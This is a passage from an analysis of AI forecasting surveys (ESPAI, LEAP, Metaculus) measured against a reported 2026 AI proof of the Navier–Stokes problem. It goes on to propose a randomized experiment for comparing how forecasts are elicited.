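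The event fits ESPAI's description closely. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems, and up to 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours. Someone could still dispute whether the phrase about human input applies, because two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

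ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year. By that definition, the milestone may have been reached before September 2026, possibly as early as September 2025, while LEAP's panellists were still answering.

Both forecasts were much too late. ESPAI's respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance of happening within 27 years, but it took less than three. A straight line between LEAP's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% around 2037 or 2038, about 12 years after the survey, but the milestone came after one year. People with inside knowledge were surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said "We didn't expect it to solve any" of the six problems.

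LEAP was closer by about 12 years, but its protocol may have had nothing to do with that. Its panellists answered nearly two years after ESPAI's 2023 respondents, and a few weeks after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Many of the more optimistic panellists also cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. News can easily move forecasts this far without a change of protocol. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the questionnaire was the same.

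A forecast on the website Metaculus also predicted an earlier date than ESPAI's. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, which is stricter than LEAP's wording. The median date was still December 2035, slightly earlier than LEAP's. Only 17 people had answered, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that LEAP's protocol is why its forecast was earlier than ESPAI's.

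LEAP's question also counts AI assistance, which should make its date earlier, but it counts only Millennium problems, which should make it later. Some panellists noted that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and concluded that 2027 and even 2030 were almost impossible. They were forecasting the prize rather than the proof, so their answers lowered the panel's probabilities for a reason unrelated to AI's ability.

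Even if the two surveys had used identical wording, a single outcome would barely show which one forecasts better. If the September proof counts as a success, LEAP's 10% forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.90, and a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64. All of these scores are bad, and the differences between them could easily disappear on the next question.

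The panellists' written reasons are more informative than the comparison of dates. Sceptics argued that these problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and current AI could only apply known techniques. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Optimists argued that proofs are easy to check and that Navier–Stokes might suit AI particularly well. At least a quarter of the experts had given an even chance or more by 2030. The optimists were right about this case, and the organisers can now identify them and check whether they also do better on other questions. AI Impacts knows that its respondents were wrong by 24 years, but it has no record of their reasons.

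### What a fair comparison would need

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These records would show which groups forecast well, but not whether an elicitation protocol helps, because the groups differ in knowledge and experience as well as in how they produce their forecasts.

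An organiser who wanted to isolate the protocol's effect would have to recruit one pool of people and assign them to protocols at random. Suppose 600 AI researchers agree to take part. A quarter answer each question once, alone. Another quarter answer twice, alone, two weeks apart. The third quarter also answer twice, but see the group's median and quartiles in between. The last quarter discuss the questions in small groups before answering again. Everyone gets the same questions, background figures and pay.

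The answers from people who respond twice, alone and without feedback, show the effect of a second look and two weeks of news. People who answer only once should do so on the days when everyone else gives their final answers. If they answered earlier, a release like o3 or Mythos could come out before the others finished and make the longer protocols look better than they are.

The organiser would then compare the median forecasts of the four quarters, not individual scores. The comparison should also include the two simple formulas from the XPT. If a formula that extends the current trend beats every protocol, the choice between protocols hardly matters for that kind of question. The analysis should include people who drop out and count their last forecast under the protocol they were assigned. Otherwise, a demanding protocol could seem accurate merely because its demands led the less careful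 forecasters to drop out.

The number of questions is a bigger obstacle than the number of people. Imagine that one protocol improves the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and that the difference between two protocols varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 independent questions, the standard error is 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so an improvement of 0.02 would just be detectable. But outcomes in AI are correlated, which is a problem here as it is for Cooke's test questions. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

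n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, that comes to about nine, and the standard error rises to 0.033. Adding more questions about the same year barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten. The remedies are also the same as for test questions: more years and a wider range of subjects.

The same experiment could measure stability without waiting for outcomes. Within each quarter, a random half would answer in the fixed-years format and the rest in the fixed-probabilities format. If discussion makes answers more stable, the gap between the formats should be smaller among people who discussed the questions. The organiser could include HLMI in this part.

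LEAP could run a small version of the experiment in its next wave. After the panel gave its first answers, a random half would see the group's answers before giving final ones, while the other half could revise without seeing them.
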